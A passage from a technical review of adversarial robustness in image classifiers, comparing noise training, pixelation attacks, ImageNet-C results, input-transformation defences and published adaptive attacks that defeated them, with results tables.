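| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L-infinity noise (4/255) | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 9.7 |
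| ViT-base, trained on L-infinity noise (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 11.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 17.2 |

The ResNet-50 rows give the cleanest comparison because those networks share a design. Training on L-infinity noise raised accuracy under noise by 38.9 points and under Pixel by 4.9, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 21.6. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and mixes their labels, did slightly better against Pixel and raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points, but gave almost no protection against noise. CutMix makes a network recognise objects from incomplete views, which may make it rely less on any one patch of detail, but Kaufmann's group did not test that explanation.

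Two large networks with no adversarial training have the highest Pixel scores. ConvNeXt-V2-large got every image wrong under noise but still classified 15.5 percent correctly under Pixel. DINOv2's noise score is misleading because a stronger search lowers it to zero, and a stronger search might lower its Pixel score too.

These networks differ from ResNet-50 in size, design and training data, so the table alone doesn't show why they do better. Comparisons within the ConvNeXt family help a little. Version 2 added a stage of training on unlabelled images and a new normalisation layer. Among networks with 198 million parameters, it raised UA2 from version 1's 10.6 percent to 19.1 percent, but raised clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. Size also helped, as version 2 with 28.6 million parameters had a UA2 of 9.8 percent.

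Noise training helped within this family too. The noise-trained ConvNeXt-base had a UA2 of 22.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for an ordinary version 1 network of the same size (89 million parameters). The ordinary network's clean accuracy was 83.8 percent.

### Why L2 noise helps more

Kaufmann's group recommend training on L2 noise as the stronger baseline for unfamiliar attacks. Their results for ResNet-50 at different training budgets show when it has an advantage:

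| Noise used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2, budget 1 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 69.1 | 6.4 |
| L2, budget 3 | 62.8 | 12.2 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 63.9 | 7.9 |
| L2, budget 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 |

The two norms gave identical results at the mildest strength, and L2 training did better at the other two. At the strongest setting, nearly all of that lead comes from the JPEG attack, under which accuracy was 39.7 percent with L2 training and 6.9 percent with L-infinity training. The averages over the other seven attacks are 10.2 and 10.4 percent. UA2 is therefore weak evidence that L2 training generalises better to unfamiliar attacks in general.

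L2 training still has the higher Pixel score, 9.7 percent against 5.2 percent for L-infinity training. A possible reason is the kind of change pixelation makes. Pixelating the high-contrast block of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 moves two of its values by 0.3, far more than an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, but the total squared change is only 0.2. An L2 budget of 5 allows a total squared change of 25, enough to pixelate 125 such blocks completely in one colour channel, or about 40 in all three. The images allowed in L2 training therefore include some with pixelated high-contrast detail, which the L-infinity budget excludes.

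### The opposite result on ImageNet-C

The same noise-trained networks score worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the fixed corruptions of ImageNet-C. The table gives mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) and average accuracy under random and optimised versions of the eight ImageNet-UA attacks.

| ResNet-50 training | mCE (%) | Accuracy, random versions (%) | Accuracy, optimised versions (%) |
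|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| L-infinity noise (8/255) | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| L2 noise (budget 5) | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

Mixup, AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images without attacking the network. They raised accuracy in every column of the table, but it stayed below 5 percent under optimised attacks. Noise training scored worst on fixed and random changes and best on optimised ones.

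Much of the harm that noise training does on ImageNet-C comes from lower accuracy on all images. Between clean images and random versions of the attacks, the ordinary network lost 20.9 points of accuracy, the L-infinity network 13.9 and the L2 network 12.9, but the two noise-trained networks were about 20 points less accurate on clean images. A comparison with AlexNet also supports this explanation. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5 percent of clean images and the L2-trained ResNet-50 43.9 percent, yet the ResNet-50 makes about 11 percent fewer errors on corrupted images.

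Noise training also helps most where an attacker has the most influence. It makes the network less sensitive to small changes, which amounts to shrinking the gradient that the attacker follows. Random pixelation barely lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy, so a smaller gradient could help little there, while pixelation chosen by an attacker lowered it by 70 points. Noise training also reduces clean accuracy, which lowers accuracy under both kinds of pixelation, but only accuracy under attack has enough room to improve to make up for that loss.

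The effect of noise training also depends on the type of corruption. Yin's group found that noise-trained networks do worse than ordinary ones on fog, which acts mainly on low spatial frequencies. ImageNet-C's overall score averages results on fog, pixelation and 13 other corruptions, so it is a poor guide to how noise training affects pixelated images.

### Harm to large-scale features

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, measured this trade-off with an image generator, BigGAN. The early layers of a generator fix an object's shape and colour, and the later ones add texture. The method works in four steps:

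1. Generate a picture that the classifier labels correctly, and pick a wrong label at random.
2. Add small adjustments to the generator's internal signals, scaled to how much each signal normally varies.
3. Use the classifier's gradient to push the picture towards the wrong label, slowly relaxing the limit on the size of the adjustments.
4. Ask five people whether the picture still shows the original category.

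The table gives the average size of adjustment that produced the wrong label, so larger numbers mean a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | First six layers (broad features) | Middle six | Last six (fine features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity noise | 29 | 22 | 102 |

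Training on noise made ResNet-50 14 to 19 times as robust to changes in fine features, but about a third as robust to changes in broad ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a noise-trained network learns to ignore fine texture and rely on broad features. Some of those may be unreliable clues, such as the colour of the background, so changing them does more harm than before. On handwritten digits, noise training did not affect robustness to broad changes, perhaps because such small, simple images have few levels of detail.

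Coarsening removes fine detail and leaves shape and colour largely in place, so it is almost the opposite of a change to broad features. These results therefore do not predict that noise training harms accuracy on coarse images. If the explanation is right, a network that relies on broad features should lose less accuracy when an attacker removes fine ones, and the noise-trained ResNet-50s did lose less under the Pixel attack.

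### Training for several or unforeseen attacks

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish defences by what the defender knows. A defender may prepare for one known attack, several at once, or attacks that nobody has described yet. Pixelation is an unforeseen attack for a network trained only on noise.

Perceptual adversarial training prepares for unforeseen attacks by replacing the norm with an estimate of how different two pictures look. With φ(*x*) for the hidden signals of an image classifier that receives *x*, the trainer searches among the images *x*′ with

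$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

This set can include slight warps, colour shifts and blurs as well as noise. Its weakness is that a neural network measures the distance. If that network is too sensitive to pixelation, as ordinary classifiers are, it will rate a pixelated picture as very different from the original, and the training may never include it.

Variational regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's high-level features vary too much between altered versions of the same picture. Kaufmann's group tested both methods on ResNet-50s with 100 ImageNet categories:

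| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L-infinity noise (8/255) | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| L2 noise | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| Perceptual | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| Perceptual, with regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 |

Perceptual training scored only 1.2 points higher on UA2 than training on L2 noise, though its clean accuracy was also 3.4 points higher. Regularisation raised UA2 by 3.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

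Gains were larger on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Meta Noise Generation reached a UA2 of 51.1 percent by training a second network to produce the noise that best prepares a classifier for several norms at once. Kaufmann's main text compares this with 21.4 percent for a network trained on L2 noise, but a network trained on L-infinity noise had already reached 39.8 percent, so the fair gain is 11.3 points. PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns, raised the UA2 of a network trained at 4/255 from 37.3 to 45.1 percent and its clean accuracy from 89.3 to 91.4 percent. Extra data helped about as much, since a network trained on L-infinity noise reached 51.5 percent with a training set enlarged a thousandfold by a diffusion model.

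Averages like these don't show how a classifier performs against the attack that works best. Dai and colleagues report that the best defence on a benchmark of many attacks kept only 3.3 percent accuracy against its worst one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a later review, describes that benchmark as covering 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths each. It notes that average robustness to multiple attacks is improving while the worst case remains below random guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because an attacker steers the classifier away from the right answer. The worst-case figure depends on how strong the strongest attacks are, so it is a poor guide to accuracy under mild ones.

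Dai and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to withstand every future attack, and that defenders should plan to update models after release. They require such a defence to stay robust to earlier attacks, have some robustness to a new one, recover quickly once the new attack appears, and keep its accuracy on clean images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) implements part of this by adapting an adversarially trained model to each new attack. *Auto-ART* reports more than 100 combinations of attacks in its tests, and describes its penalty as acting on the scores the network gives each label.

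Pixelation suits this approach because a defender can produce unlimited training examples of it. The updated model would still need to be tested on larger blocks or a different grid, since robustness to one transformation often does not carry over to others.

### Coarsening the image as a defence

Coarsening can also protect a classifier from noise, because averaging pixels cancels most of the noise if the attacker did not account for coarsening. A defender can coarsen images before passing them to any existing classifier, without retraining it.

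Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations of this general type on ImageNet. Two of them change an image's scale or colours more than its spatial detail.

- Cropping takes 30 random 90-pixel squares from the image, enlarges each to 224 pixels and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Colour reduction rounds each red, green and blue value to one of eight levels.
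- JPEG compression at quality 75 rounds off faint wave patterns.
- Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the others.
- Quilting rebuilds the image from 5 × 5 patches, each chosen from a million patches of unattacked photographs.

For total variation minimisation, let *M* equal 1 for the values that the step keeps and 0 for the rest. The rebuilt image *z* minimises

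$$\|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Here ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and TV(*z*) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. The first term keeps the image close to the surviving values, and the second penalises fine variation, including noise.

Attacks on an unprotected ResNet-50 nearly always succeeded. When the attacker knew the network but not the defence, cropping restored accuracy to 40–60 percent, and total variation minimisation and quilting restored it to 30–40 percent, compared with 76 percent on clean images. Results improved when Guo and colleagues trained the networks on transformed images. They argued that total variation minimisation and quilting would be hard to defeat even for an attacker who knew about them, because both use randomness and neither has a usable gradient.

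### Attacks that go through the coarsening step

An attacker who knows about the coarsening step can attack it and the classifier together. For pixelation this takes no special technique. Block averaging *P* is linear, and any two pixels in a block influence each other's output equally, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, L\big(f(P(x)),y\big) = P\Big(\nabla_u\, L(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=P(x)}\Big)$$

The gradient is the ordinary gradient averaged over each block. PGD can follow it as usual, and the resulting noise is constant within each block, so it survives the averaging.

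JPEG compression and colour reduction use rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random steps cause another problem, because the gradient for one random crop may not help with the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave a remedy for each. Suppose the defence applies a step *g* that changes the image only slightly. The attacker runs the real *g* when computing the classifier's answer but pretends that it does nothing when computing the gradient:

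$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The approximation is wrong in detail, but over many steps it points the right way often enough. When *g* is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws *t*:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Guo's strongest defence from over 60 percent to zero, using the smallest attack strength Guo's group had considered. Another defence randomly enlarged and padded the image, and its designers had called an attack over all the possible choices computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over these random choices lowered its accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, found that seven relied on hiding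 the gradient, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

### Why rounding colours fails on photographs

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether choosing better rounding levels could make this type of defence work. They studied rounding colours, not averaging blocks, but note that similar arguments apply to steps that work on patches.

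Rounding removes noise unless the noise pushes a value into a different level. With two levels, 0 and 1, a value of 0.1 still rounds to 0 after an attacker adds 0.3. But adding just 0.02 to a value of 0.49 makes it round to 1 instead of 0, so rounding magnifies the change about fiftyfold. Block averaging never magnifies noise in this way.

The defence therefore works when nearly all pixel values lie far from the boundaries between levels. On handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black and white, reducing pixel values to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy under L-infinity noise of 0.3 from 0 to 75.4 percent. Clean accuracy barely changed, and Chen and colleagues could prove a minimum level of robustness.

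Colour photographs contain every intermediate value. On CIFAR-10, with a mild budget of 2/255, the results were much worse:

| Levels per colour | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 92.7 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 83.7 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 18.1 |
| 2, with retraining | 80.4 | 46.4 |

Rounding pixel values to many levels leaves the boundaries between levels so close together that small noise can cross them, while rounding to few levels destroys the image. Retraining the network on two-level images helped, but adversarial training without rounding reached 45.5 percent accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget four times as large, and kept 87.3 percent clean accuracy. Choosing the levels to suit the dataset did not solve the problem on photographs either.

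Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) replied in *Essential Features* that one set of colours for a whole dataset is too crude, since a single image may have only a few well-separated colours. Their defence blurs smooth areas strongly and edges weakly, then reduces each image to its own palette, so an attacker has to shift whole regions together. Combined with adversarial training, it raised accuracy under L-infinity noise from 43.9 to 53.3 percent on aerial photographs and from 76.0 to 80.7 percent on ten ImageNet categories. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under L2 noise from 20.2 to 38.5 percent. Feng and colleagues used attacks designed for the defence, but these had to rely on approximate gradients because choosing a palette is not a smooth operation. The gains are best read as upper limits until the defence has been tested against stronger attacks.

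### Why randomness does not settle the matter

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems with randomizing the coarsening step to make attacks harder.

Most random defences were not random enough to require attacks that average the gradient over random draws. Gao and colleagues repeated earlier attacks on five of these defences without the averaging, and succeeded on 96.1 to 100 percent of images. Against Guo's defence, the attack without averaging succeeded 99.0 percent of the time with 1,000 gradient computations, while the averaging attack had used 30,000. Each step uses a new random draw, so many small steps partly average over the randomness.

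Defences with more randomness lower accuracy on clean images, and designers usually repair this by training the network on randomly altered images. But if the network gives the same answer whatever the alteration, the alteration doesn't protect it. In a simple model with one input number *x*, Gao and colleagues proved that the protection strictly decreases as this invariance grows. Two equally common classes have *x* centred on +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier returns the sign of *x*. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, and retraining corrects for the shift.

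Their formulas give the following results if the attacker can move *x* by 0.5 and the random number has a standard deviation of 1:

| Stage | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survive the attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

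Gao and colleagues measure robustness here only on images that the classifier got right before the attack, and by that measure the defence appears to help. Accuracy over all images is lower with the defence than without it, and the majority vote returns both figures to their values without the defence. In this example the randomness never makes the classifier right more often under attack.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

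The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) resized each 32-pixel CIFAR image to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, then enlarged the smaller versions back to 32. It added noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, and stacked the four versions into one input for a ResNet-152 to classify.

They also used predictions from the network's intermediate layers, having found that an attack on the final answer often leaves earlier layers with the right one. An ordinary average would let one badly fooled layer dominate, so they combined the layers with a rule they call CrossMax:

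1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each category's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each category, take the third-highest remaining score across the layers, and choose the category where it is largest.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without adversarial training, reached 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about 5 points above the best specialised defence. Attacks on the network also produced recognisable changes, such as cat-like features when the target class was "cat", which they took as a sign that the network processed images more as people do.

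Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the original test had missed most of the successful attacks. They first checked the test by altering the network so that every image was certain to have a misclassified neighbour within the budget. The original attack found one only 60 percent of the time. The loss also had many sharp spikes, partly because of the random noise and shifts.

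They then trained the defence with its public code and attacked it on 100 images per dataset, adding one improvement at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Noise built on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
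| More steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of two such attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attacker a usable gradient, and the resulting noise also fooled the version with CrossMax. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from the difficulty of finding such noise. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that recognisable attack patterns do not prove that a network is robust.

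The first version of their evaluation also had an error. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 stages and measured each stage's noise budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The noise reached about 16/255 after two stages and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang's group confirmed the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack.

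Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers, and measured more than 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100. That preliminary figure does not contradict the 13.6 percent, because the two come from different networks and attacks. Both are far below the original 48 percent.

Fort argues that some of the remaining failures are not errors. At a lecture, an audience choosing from a short list of labels mostly agreed with the network that an attacked image of a house showed a road and an attacked image of the sea showed a mountain. The demonstration used two images, and a short list makes it easier to accept a wrong label. But CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and noise of 8/255 that follows broad shapes can be visible in them. The assumption that small noise never changes the correct label may not hold for every image.

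Newer defences that clean an image before classification have had similar trouble. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the image, then uses an image generator to remove both that noise and the attacker's. *Auto-ART* describes work showing that many evaluations of this method computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and so overestimated its robustness.

### Which inferences are sound

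Logic connects the two kinds of test only where their sets of images overlap. If every image in *S*₁(*x*) is also in *S*₂(*x*), then

$$\text{accuracy over } S_2 \;\le\; \text{accuracy over } S_1$$

where both are true worst-case accuracies. A guarantee against noise therefore covers only images that pixelation has barely changed, and conclusions about the rest need evidence from experiments.

| Inference | Sound? | Reason |
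|---|---|---|
| A classifier with a proof against noise is safe from coarsening within the budget | Yes | The proof covers those images |
| Training a network on noise will help against chosen pixelation | Probably, a little | Accuracy rose from 0.3 to 5.2 and 9.7 percent for ResNet-50 |
| The classifier with higher accuracy under noise will do better against chosen pixelation | No | The L-infinity ResNet-50 beat the L2 one under noise, 38.9 to 34.1 percent, and lost under Pixel, 5.2 to 9.7 |
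| A classifier that always fails under noise will always fail under chosen pixelation | No | ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 0.0 and 15.5 percent |
| A good ImageNet-C score means robustness to chosen changes | No | DeepAugment had the best mCE in its comparison but only 3.0 percent accuracy under optimised attacks |
| A coarsening step that removes existing noise will stop an attacker who knows about it | No | Guo's defences fell to zero |

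Even perfect robustness to coarsening does not imply robustness to noise. A classifier that pixelates every image before classifying it is immune to an attacker who blends blocks with their averages on the same grid, but it may fail on every image when the attacker adds faint noise that is constant across each block. Its immunity to pixelation is also limited, because shifting the grid or using larger blocks changes the averages the classifier receives.
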